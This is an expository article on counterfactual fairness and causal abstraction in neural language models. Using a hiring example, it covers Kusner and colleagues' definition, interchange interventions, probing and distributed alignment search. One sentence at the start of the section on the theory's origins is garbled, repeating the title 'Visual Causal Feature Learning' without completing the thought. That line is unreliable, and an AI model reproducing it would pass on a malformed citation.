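# Causal abstraction for counterfactual fairness in neural language models

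## Counterfactual fairness, causal models and activations

An automated decision procedure is counterfactually fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person's gender, race or other protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not affect the decision. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal graph correctly describes a complicated system, and researchers use it to test claims about what happens inside neural networks. Both ideas apply to a language model that screens job applications. The model can infer an applicant's gender from a first name and use it in the internal calculations that produce its answer. Someone who found where the network represents gender could try to remove its influence there, then check whether the answers still depend on gender.

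Suppose a language model reads a job application and answers yes or no. The application gives the applicant's first name, Emily, and one qualification, five years of experience, but doesn't state her gender. Whether the answer is fair to Emily depends on what the model would have answered if she had applied as a man. To determine that, we need to work out what else in her application would have been different.

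### A causal model of applicants

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable from its causes and from background factors, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. In their notation the model is a triple (U, V, F): background factors U, observable variables V, and the functions F that connect them. For applicants like Emily, let A be gender, with A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men, and let

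$$\text{experience} = 6 - 2A + U.$$

The numbers are invented. If U averages zero, men in this population average six years of experience and women four, perhaps because of career breaks or because employers were slower to hire women. U covers whatever makes one person's career longer or shorter than the average for their gender.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting people who already have that value, and the difference matters a lot for fairness.

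With this in hand Kusner and colleagues define a predictor $\hat{Y}$ as counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute A = a and other features X = x,

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a] \;=\; \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a]$$

for every output y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The subscript is the value to which an intervention sets A. Both sides carry the same condition after the bar, the facts about the actual person, so the equation compares Emily with Emily. It compares probabilities because the facts about a person usually leave some doubt about U.

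Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, which the causality literature calls abduction, action and prediction: infer the background factors from what is known about the person, change the attribute, and recompute everything downstream of it. Suppose for now that a very simple predictor makes the decision, with

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{experience}$$

and a yes for any score of 60 or more. Emily has five years, so her score is 50 and the answer is no. For the abduction step, put her facts into the equation: 5 = 6 − 2 + U, which gives U = 1. For the action step, set A to 0. For the prediction step, run the equations again with U still at 1. Experience comes out as 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 years, the score as 70, and the answer as yes. The predictor is not counterfactually fair to Emily.

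It also doesn't take gender as an input. Its only input is experience, through which gender affects the score. The common policy of just leaving the protected attribute out of the data is called "fairness through unawareness", and this is the standard way it fails. Kusner and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of some racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour therefore charges that group more, even if it never records race.

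The repair may require the predictor to use the attribute as an input. The score 10 × (experience + 2A) simplifies to 60 + 10U. Intervening on A does not change U, so Emily gets 70 in both worlds. This follows from a general result in the paper, that any function of variables A does not influence, directly or indirectly, is counterfactually fair.

Comparing Emily with a real man who also has five years of experience, call him Tom, can't replace the counterfactual comparison. The original predictor gives them both 50, so it looks fair. But Tom's facts give 5 = 6 + U, so his U is −1, and he is not the man Emily would have been. The repaired score is 70 for Emily and 50 for Tom, although their applications list the same five years. An employer who regards experience as a good reason to hire may well object to that. Kusner and colleagues allow for variants of the definition in which the attribute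 may act through some paths and not others.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested the method on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades. The method regressed earlier grades and entrance-exam scores on race and sex, kept only the part that race and sex did not explain (the equivalent of recovering U), and predicted from that. Its typical prediction error was 0.918, against 0.873 for a model with all the data and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Fairness, on this definition and under this causal model, slightly reduced accuracy.

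The qualification about the causal model is serious. If the coefficient in Emily's equation had been 0 instead of −2, her score would not have changed. Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can in general verify such equations, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Any claim about what a particular woman's career would have been if she had been a man is therefore a conjecture.

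### The network as a causal model

Neural networks are much easier to deal with in this respect, since anyone who has a network's weights also has its equations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other token positions into each vector, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, including "yes" and "no". An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so an application of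 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

Each of these numbers is a fixed function of numbers computed earlier, so the network is already a structural causal model, with activations as its variables and equations given by its weights. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) write this model for a single layer and position as two functions, one taking the text x to an activation h and the other taking h to the output y.

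Interventions are then easy and exact. One runs the model up to some layer, overwrites an activation (or a few of the numbers in it) and lets the remaining layers run as usual. This is the same operation as replacing one equation by a constant. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, where no researcher can measure and set the small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". Similarly, no one can set Emily's gender at birth and rerun her career. The network's graph starts from the text of her application, so it does not include how gender affected the five years written there. That effect belongs to a population graph, a causal graph of people, which no amount of access to the network will supply.

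### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Complete access to a network's 13 million numbers does not by itself explain what the network does. According to a blog post by the Stanford AI Lab, one can trace every arithmetic operation in a network and still be unable to answer questions such as whether it treats all groups fairly. That question uses the concept of a group, but the arithmetic has no variable named "group". The goal is to propose a simple causal model that has such a variable, the high-level model H, and then test whether it is true of the network N.

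Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three digits. The network always gives the right answer, but it could be adding them in any of several ways. Suppose H is the procedure that adds the first two digits to get a partial sum S, then adds the third, and someone suspects that location L in the network carries S.

We take two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6). In H, S is 9 on the source. If we run H on the base with S set to 9 instead of 3, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. We then do the same to the network. We run it on the source and record the activation at L, then run it on the base, overwrite L with the recorded activation and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. If the network outputs 12, that is some evidence for the hypothesis.

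If the output is 6 instead, the swap made no difference, so the network did not use whatever L contains here. An output of 15 suggests that L already carried the sum of all three digits. If the output is 9, L probably carried only one digit, but this pair of inputs cannot show which, because 4 + 2 + 3, 1 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 6 all equal 9. All these networks output 6 on (1, 2, 3) without the swap, so no test of ordinary behaviour would distinguish them.

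Stating the general claim requires an alignment, which pairs each variable in H with its own part of the network's activations. The parts may not overlap, and activations that correspond to nothing in H go into a leftover set that the analysis ignores. The alignment must also match values, so the vector that appears at L on the source (4, 5, 6) counts as "S = 9". The alignment fails if two inputs produce the same vector at L but have different partial sums.

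Write Z for a variable of H and Π(Z) for the activations paired with it. H is a causal abstraction of N, as far as Z is concerned, if

$$H_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) \;=\; N_{\Pi(Z) \leftarrow \Pi(Z)(s)}(b) \qquad \text{for every base } b \text{ and every source } s.$$

The left side is the output of H on the base b with Z set to the value it has on the source s, and the right side is the output of the network N after the matching swap. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the equation only requires H and N to give the same output. The causal claim adds the requirement that the equation also hold when b and s differ. If H has several intermediate variables, the equation must hold for swaps of each one and of several at once.

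Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs, all of which a computer can check. Job applications have too many possible pairs to check them all, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs on which the neural network and the causal model give the same output.

For the hiring model, H might have one variable for the gender that the text conveys and another for qualifications, with the answer depending on both. Suppose the base is an application from Emily, who has five years of experience, and the source is one from James, who has nine. The swap replaces only the activations at the aligned site, which is the site paired with gender. If H is right, the network should give the same answer that H gives for a man with five years of experience. If it answers as though the applicant had nine years, the site also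 carried information about experience.

Swaps of this kind work in real language models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", replacing only the part of the base's activation that carries the starting month with the same part from the source should produce December, two months after October. They located that part with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space that best match a high-level variable. At the last token position, just before the MLP of layer 18, the swap gave the predicted month on nearly every pair. Just after that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had by then begun to combine the starting month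 with the number of months to add.

### Where the theory came from

Causal abstraction began as a problem about scientific models in general. *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014)

*Visual Causal Feature Learning*, an early paper on images, treats the visual cause of a behaviour as one variable built from many pixels. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) then asked, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, when two causal models at different levels of detail agree about the effects of interventions. For example, one model might describe a gas by its molecules and the other by its temperature.

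Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on the heart, so an intervention on "total cholesterol" has no definite result: two diets can raise it by the same amount, and one can help the patient while the other does harm. A variable called "gender" in a model of a network could fail in the same way, for instance if first names and pronouns affected the answer differently.

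Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found the 2017 definition too permissive and proposed a series of stricter ones. The strictest, constructive abstraction, divides the low-level variables into groups and gives each high-level variable its own group. The alignments described above come from this definition. Their full condition is stronger than the equation for swaps because, as Sutter and colleagues note, it also covers interventions with values that do not arise from running the model on a source input. This matters for fairness because one obvious repair is to overwrite gender with zeros or an average, and there may be no applicant whose text produces such a vector.

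Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in 2021. Besides the adding example, their paper studied BERT, an early transformer, on a difficult test of logical inference between sentences. BERT got 88% of the answers right, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Interchange interventions showed that BERT had partly reproduced the tree-shaped procedure behind the correct answers, but revealed no such structure in the older network. In *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*, Zur (2023) linked this work to fairness by proposing to use an alignment for a protected attribute to make a model counterfactually fair. Geiger and colleagues published the general theory in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extending the definitions to concepts spread over many overlapping neurons, as is usual in language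 models.

### Why probing is not enough

An easier way to look for gender in a network is to collect activations from many applications, label each with the applicant's gender, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about gender, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

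Geiger and colleagues showed in 2021, with another tiny adding network, that a probe can recover a value the network doesn't use. The network has three hidden units. On the digits i, j and k, unit 1 computes i + j, unit 2 computes i + j + k, and unit 3 computes k. The output copies unit 2 and doesn't depend on the other two. A probe on unit 1 recovers i + j perfectly, so anyone relying on probes would conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then the third. Swapping activations between two inputs tests this hypothesis. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold 9, 15 and 6. Putting the source's 9 into unit 1 during the base run leaves the output at 6, but the hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

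Larger models show the same gap. In Llama-3.1-8B the activations for the twelve months lie on a circle, and probes recover the circle at the month's own token across the layers. But interventions by Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model adds six and eight to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and only then converts 14 into February, rather than counting months by moving round the circle. When they took the relevant part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

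For the hiring model, a probe that reads Emily's gender with 99% accuracy is no evidence that her gender affected the answer. A swap that changes the answer is much better evidence, but it can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model with an added neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. Swapping that neuron's value alone doesn't change the output. But if the alignment picks a direction halfway between that neuron and a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, a swap between "the man" and "the woman" moves the activation along both. The verb can then change from "is" to "are", which wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs agree with gender. Sutter and colleagues conclude that agreement under interchange interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about what a network computes,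 even when the alignment is only a rotation of the activations.

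## Stating the fairness claim and drawing its causal graph

Any claim that the hiring model treats Emily fairly depends on two causal graphs. Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness on the population graph, which describes how gender affects people's lives. Causal abstraction tests the high-level model H, which describes what the network computes from a finished application.

The two graphs meet at the text. Emily's gender can reach the answer by at least two routes:

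- gender → first name → gender as the network infers it → answer
- gender → career → years of experience stated → qualifications → answer

Only the steps after the text belong to H.

The same model can look fair on one graph and unfair on the other. Suppose tests of H show that the answer depends only on qualifications, so the network ignores names and pronouns. If the network rewards years of experience, it is still not counterfactually fair to Emily, who would have had seven years instead of five as a man, under the equation assumed for her. Conversely, if a network computed the repaired score, which credits women with two extra years, deleting gender from the network would make it unfair.

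The two graphs are easy to confuse. Zur restates counterfactual fairness as equal predictions for an input and an edited copy in which only the sensitive attribute differs. The thesis also suggests that discovering the causal structure inside a network can help when no causal model of society is available. But the edit changes only a text, and the discovered structure describes how the network processes words such as "five years", which is not evidence about why Emily has five years.

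### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that the answer stays the same when someone swaps only the name or the pronouns. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied this word-swap claim in classifiers that detect toxic comments. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. For a classifier f and a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of texts that result from exchanging identity words on a fixed list. The requirement is

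$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x),$$

where ε is the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. Garg and colleagues describe this as more limited than general counterfactual fairness. It needs no graph of the population, only a list of words and some texts that contain them.

Replacing every word on the list with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the text trivially satisfies the word-swap claim, because it guarantees that the outputs match. But this fails in the same way as fairness through unawareness, since other words, such as the name of a women's college, can still reveal the identity.

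Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, is a much stronger claim. It holds fixed only what does not causally depend on the attribute. Emily's comparison text therefore has a man's name and seven years of experience. Writing it requires a population graph with equations, records of people to fit the equations to, and a way to turn a changed record back into an application.

The choice of protected attributes also has to fit the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues argue that if race is protected and a mother's race is a cause of her child's, then the mother's race should normally be protected too. Otherwise a predictor could use the mother's race freely and still satisfy the definition of counterfactual fairness.

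Records can also misrepresent what they are meant to measure. Kusner and colleagues imagine a city that predicts crime from arrest records to allocate police. Housing is segregated, so race affects where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. Someone without an arrest record may have committed a crime and not been caught. A graph that treats arrests as crimes would carry the policing pattern into every counterfactual computed from it. Hiring data has a similar weakness if "successful applicant" means someone a past manager chose to promote.

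A path-specific claim lies between these two. It is the claim that the protected attribute doesn't affect the answer through causal paths that someone has judged impermissible. For example, an employer might accept that gender affects the answer through experience but not through the name. This claim requires the population graph, the records, and a decision about whether each path is permissible.

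| Claim | What changes in Emily's application | Causal graph | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swap | Name and pronouns | None for the population | Texts, and a list of words to exchange |
| Path-specific | Whatever lies on the forbidden paths | Population graph, with each path marked as permitted or forbidden | Records of people, and reasons for permitting a path |
| Counterfactual fairness | Name, pronouns and everything else that gender affected | Population graph with equations | Records of people, and a way to turn a changed record into text |

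The path-specific claim is close to the word-swap claim if the employer permits every path through qualifications, and close to counterfactual fairness if the employer permits none.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, give the most developed version of the path-specific approach for language models. They divide the gap in outcomes between two groups into three parts. A direct effect goes straight from the protected attribute to the outcome. An indirect effect passes through mediators, which are variables that the attribute influences. A spurious effect comes from a background characteristic, such as age, that happens to be associated with the attribute.

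Let Y be the outcome and W the mediators, and code women as 1 and men as 0, as before. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, the difference between the average woman's outcome and the average man's is

$$\underbrace{E[Y_{1,W_0}\mid 0]-E[Y_0\mid 0]}_{\text{direct}}\;+\;\underbrace{E[Y_1\mid 0]-E[Y_{1,W_0}\mid 0]}_{\text{indirect}}\;+\;\underbrace{E[Y_1\mid 1]-E[Y_1\mid 0]}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

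The number after each bar marks the group being averaged over. The unusual term, $Y_{1,W_0}$, is the outcome if an intervention made the person a woman but left the mediators as they would have been for a man.

A biased employer might score applicants at 10 × experience − 5A, where experience follows the earlier equation, 6 − 2A + U. The average man has six years of experience and scores 60. If he were a woman with the same experience, the score would be 55, so the direct effect is −5. If his experience also changed, to four years, the score would fall from 55 to 35, so the indirect effect is −20. The average actual woman also scores 35, so the spurious effect is zero.

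In a synthetic population that Okanović and colleagues built from known equations, all three parts affect the income gap. Women are 9.27 percentage points more likely than men to earn under $50,000. The direct effect of sex contributes 6.65 points and the indirect effect 6.96. These add up to more than the gap because women in this population are older on average and older people earn more, which offsets 4.34 points. Someone who looked only at the total gap would therefore underestimate the effect of sex on salaries.

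In the paper's main example, an analyst wants fictional applicants for testing an employment-support service. She gives a language model a sex and an age from census data and asks for a story that includes education, employment status and salary. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences that arise through education. The legal term for such exceptions is "business necessity", under which an employer can sometimes justify using a characteristic even though doing so produces a disparity between groups.

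In the formal version, the analyst lists the variables that justify an exception for a given outcome. A path is permitted if it passes through at least one of them. Listing education for salary permits sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary, while sex → salary and sex → employment → salary remain forbidden. If a listed variable has a cause that sex also affects, the list should include that cause. Listing employment but not education breaks this rule, because education affects employment. The analyst can then separate the paths only under the stronger assumption that people keep their rank among comparable people when the causes of an outcome change.

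The method estimates how the attributes are distributed in a real population, uses a causal graph taken from a library or suggested by another language model, and adjusts the data to remove the effects the analyst has rejected. It then draws a set of values from the adjusted data, puts them in the prompt and has the language model write a story based on them. None of these steps reads or changes the language model's internals.

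Okanović and colleagues tried this with four open models of 4 to 31 billion parameters, on three American surveys and the synthetic population. They used another language model to extract the attributes from the stories. With all three effects removed and no exceptions, the average gap in final outcomes such as salary and diabetes was 0.54 percentage points, compared with 6.56 in the reference populations. For intermediate outcomes such as income and obesity, it was 0.64, compared with 8.65. The direct, indirect and spurious parts were also small, so the low totals did not come from large effects cancelling out.

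With education permitted, the salary gap in the synthetic population fell only from 9.27 points to 4.15. Some of the remaining gap comes through education, which the analyst chose to allow, but these totals can't separate that part from forbidden effects that the method failed to remove.

These results describe the adjusted data more than the language models. The "before" figures describe the populations, not stories that the models wrote unaided, and the models did not choose the salaries afterwards. A hiring model has to produce the answer itself, so the method as it stands does not apply to Emily's case. Another of the paper's experiments is more informative about the models because they had to fill in the values themselves, with no population data in the prompt. Their average error in reproducing the populations' final gaps ranged from 4.1 to 10.3 points, depending on the model, compared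 with less than 0.7 when the prompt included the sampled values. So one cannot infer a population graph from a language model's own guesses about people.

The effects above are averages, so the average direct effect can be zero even if a model favours some women and penalises others by the same amount. Counterfactual fairness rules this out because it requires a separate comparison for each person.

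### Making counterfactual pairs

Testing any of these claims on a text requires a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and in whatever the claim allows it to affect. Templates are the simplest source. Zur used sentence pairs such as "he feels happy" and "she feels happy", where only the pronoun changes. These pairs are tightly controlled, but they don't resemble job applications. Some template pairs are not counterfactual. One set of sentences about professions includes "the doctor said that" and "the nurse said that". As Zur points out, doctors and nurses differ in more than the gender stereotype, so a hiring model ought to distinguish them.

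Swapping words in natural text is harder because the rest of the text may depend on the word. Turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple" takes two coordinated changes, but a program that swaps single words makes only one. Other swaps change the meaning. "That's so gay" is often an insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. They worked around the problem by concentrating on comments that human raters had labelled nontoxic, because swapping identity words in a harmless comment seldom produces an attack. Nobody has labelled job applications this way, and an application that mentions maternity leave or a women's football team reads oddly once Emily becomes James.

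Applications seldom state race in a word that researchers can swap, so researchers change the applicant's name instead. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, discuss the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, and résumé quality mattered more for the white names. Because the names were assigned randomly, they must have caused the difference in callbacks, but race may not be the only reason, since a first name also suggests a person's age, class and sometimes religion. Testing many names for each group helps, but only if the two groups of names don't differ consistently in the class or age they suggest.

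Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" while leaving the schools, address and work history alone also does not replace a typical white applicant with a typical Black one. The new résumé may describe very few real people, or none. Mossé and colleagues, who raise this difficulty, think the comparison can still be useful. The unusual résumé is the right one for an investigator who believes that Black graduates of mostly white schools should have the same chances as their classmates. But this is a moral reason for choosing the pair, and finding no difference on such pairs doesn't show how the model treats applicants from schools that more Black students attend.

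The last option is to have a language model rewrite the whole application. The rewrite can read naturally and change experience along with the name, but the rewriting model determines which parts of the application gender affects. If it also makes the tone less confident or replaces an engineering job with an administrative one, comparing the two applications measures the rewriting model's stereotypes as well as the hiring model's.

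Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, report a related failure. They steered a model towards a different gender and regenerated a short biography, using random choices consistent with the original text. The new biography no longer fitted the original person's profession. They propose representing the profession as a separate variable, inferring its counterfactual value, and favouring texts that match it. Someone still has to decide which features to protect this way. A rewrite of Emily's application that must keep her experience at five years tests the word-swap claim, whereas a test of counterfactual fairness needs the version with seven years.

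Choosing the values before any model writes anything, as Okanović and colleagues do, is probably safer. They could then check each story against those values, and in one set of tests between 98.7% and 99.99% of the values matched, depending on the model. This kind of check covers only the listed attributes, so it would not detect a change of tone.

### Can gender or race be a variable?

The discussion so far has treated gender and race as variables that one can set while holding other things fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this is a conceptual mistake. They challenge modularity, the assumption in causal models that one can alter any single mechanism in the graph without changing how the others work. Without modularity, the separation into direct and indirect effects has no meaning.

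Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. If someone draws "Catholic" as one variable, with arrows to belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass, modularity implies that one could intervene to send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would remain the same thing with the same effects on everything else. This is absurd, because the beliefs and practices are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than effects of it. The relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its atoms. They argue that a single Catholic who never goes to Mass is not a counterexample, because a causal graph is supposed to describe how the category works in general, and an exceptional individual doesn't change the category.

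Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then apply the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example in textbooks on causality. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws sex as a cause of both department choice and admission, and treats the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. Without all such associations, they argue, the variable is only a set of physical traits, and discrimination based on physical traits is not what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

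The same objection applies to Emily's equation, which treats being a woman as a cause of a shorter career. If the expectation that women will interrupt their careers is part of what gender is, the question of how long her career would have been "had only her gender been different" has no clear meaning.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They consider three views of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves no variable to change. Constructivists hold that history and social power created racial categories, which makes race hard to separate from the injustice that gave it its meaning. The third view, that race is a biological trait, does provide a variable to set, but they regard it as scientifically outdated and harmful. They also reject intervening on the perception of race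 instead, a suggestion they attribute to Kusner and colleagues, because people do not agree on what they perceive.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism is partly mistaken because they take counterfactual fairness to assume that everything else about the person stays the same. That is closer to the word-swap claim, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition lets everything downstream of the attribute change. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race, and that question does apply to the definition. They propose ten matters to settle before using a counterfactual, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted, why they hold some features fixed, and what they lose by turning race into a random variable.

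Mossé and colleagues accept the constructivist view but deny that it rules out causal models. They use causal abstraction, with a detailed model that describes people instead of a network. They compare race to a colour. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was red and that it pecked because the object was crimson. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, so the two variables belong in separate graphs at different levels, with an alignment between them. Similarly, race can be a high-level variable that summarises name, ancestry, schooling, neighbourhood and so on. Intervening on race means changing some of these, and modularity has to hold only within each level.

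This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but the high-level variable has a definite effect only if the different ways of changing it all have about the same effect on the outcome. Total cholesterol failed this condition. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes the race that a résumé suggests, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, but an employer may well react differently to the two changes. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible definition of race even approximately meets the condition across many situations.

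Moral questions also remain. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court considered a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissent compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Whether sex made the difference depends on whether changing his sex in the comparison also changes his sexual orientation, and no data can settle that. Mossé and colleagues' framework makes this choice explicit but leaves it to the user.

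### Restricting the variable to what the model infers

Language model researchers can avoid much of this dispute by making a narrower claim. Garg and colleagues say they change words in a text, not anyone's identity, so their intervention is well defined. Zur takes a similar approach inside the network, restricting "gender" to the effect that a noun phrase's gender has on a particular model, as measured on a particular dataset. The variable in H then stands for whatever the network infers from the text. If the network represents this variable at all, it does so as a pattern of activations, which researchers can set without having to say what a woman's career would have been if she had been a man.

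This also avoids a problem with circular causes. Social categories affect people's behaviour, which in turn shapes the categories, but a causal graph of this kind can't contain a loop. A network with fixed weights processes "she" without changing what it means to be a woman. Zur expects this defence to weaken as language models become part of online communities and begin to influence social categories.

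The restricted variable also allows a distinction that the population graph misses. Suppose Emily's application shows a two-year gap in employment. The network might use the gap to judge how much experience she has, or to infer that she is a woman and mark her down for being one. On the population graph, both uses lie on the same path, from gender through career to answer, so an employer who permits that path permits both. In H, the first use passes through qualifications and the second through inferred gender. An intervention on the network could in principle remove the use of inferred gender and keep the use of qualifications.

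The restriction also doesn't make gender independent of everything else in the network's input. Mossé and colleagues criticise proposals to treat the signal of race, rather than race itself, as the cause, because readers who have inferred an applicant's race from a name interpret the rest of the application differently. A network may do the same. If it treats "assertive" as praise for James but as a warning about Emily, then H is wrong unless it has an arrow from inferred gender to qualifications. Researchers can at least test for that arrow in a network.

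The restriction mainly leaves out Emily's history. Her application lists a five-year career whatever gender the network infers, so the claim excludes the effect of gender on her career. A model that passed every test of this kind could still reject her for having the shorter career that, in the population graph, results from her gender. In the terms of Okanović and colleagues, the restricted claim treats every path that does not pass through inferred gender as a business necessity, although nobody has argued that those paths are justified.

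The variable's meaning also depends on the pairs the researcher used to find it. Pairs of "he" and "she" can at best locate what the network does with those pronouns. They contain no non-binary applicants, a limitation Zur acknowledges, and they may miss the gender that a network infers from a hobby or a women's college. Kasirzadeh and Smart's question about whose perception of race is at issue therefore becomes the more manageable question of who chose the texts and labels. For the hiring model, such tests could support the claim that, in applications like the ones tested, its answers don't depend on the gender it infers from first names and pronouns.

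## Finding the activations that carry a protected attribute

To test whether inferred gender affects the hiring model's answers, a researcher first has to find where the network represents it. Each application produces millions of activations, and the representation of gender may span many of them. The researcher starts with a high-level model H and a list of layers and token positions to try. They then build pairs of applications with an expected answer for each pair, train an alignment on some of the pairs, and measure its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the rest.

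### Choosing a high-level model and where to look

For the hiring model, the natural first choice of H has variables for inferred gender and qualifications. Writing down rival candidates for H is also useful, because a high score is weak evidence for one candidate if a quite different one would have scored as well.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) and used it to compare three models of how a small network works. The network takes four objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The first model checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second checks only the left pair as a separate step, and the third carries the first object forward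 and does everything at the end. All three always give the right answer, so they can be distinguished only by swapping activations between inputs. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the best alignments scored 100% for the first model, 90% for the second and 52% for the third, where guessing gives about 50%.

In the hiring model, a subspace that seems to encode gender might instead encode the first name. The network might store "Emily" and compute the gender it implies only in a later layer. A second experiment in the same paper shows how to check. The researchers used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, for example whether "talking to someone in a taxi" implies "talking to someone in a car". A variable for the relation between "taxi" and "car" scored 100% in layer 9. But when they searched inside that subspace for a smaller part that carried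 only the identity of one word, that part scored up to 98%, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored 51%, so that network did represent the relation. If part of a supposed gender subspace distinguishes Emily from Anna, the site probably stores names, and the alignment may fail on names that were not in the training pairs.

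The next step is to choose a site, which is a layer and token position in the residual stream. The residual stream is the vector passed from layer to layer at each token position, so called because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. In an application, sensible positions are the last token of the first name, any later token that signals gender, and the final token, where the answer appears. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried a few hand-picked positions at every layer and kept the best.

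Whether a search finds a variable can depend on which token it examines. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 finishes sentences about two people in which one gives the other something. If Mary and John are in a shop and John hands over some milk, the right last word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wu and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second. At the final token, the IIA was about 11% just before layer 8 and about 70% just after it. At earlier tokens it was close to zero, and even a direction trained on 16 earlier tokens together reached only 3%. A researcher who had looked only at the names would have concluded that GPT-2 has no such variable. Similarly, a swap at Emily's name may do nothing in a late layer because the relevant information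 has already been copied to later tokens.

### Pairs and expected answers

In an arithmetic task, H gives the expected output of every swap. In a hiring task, nobody knows the rule that turns gender and qualifications into an answer. A researcher who guessed a rule, such as "women need seven years of experience, men need five", would be testing that guess as well as the location.

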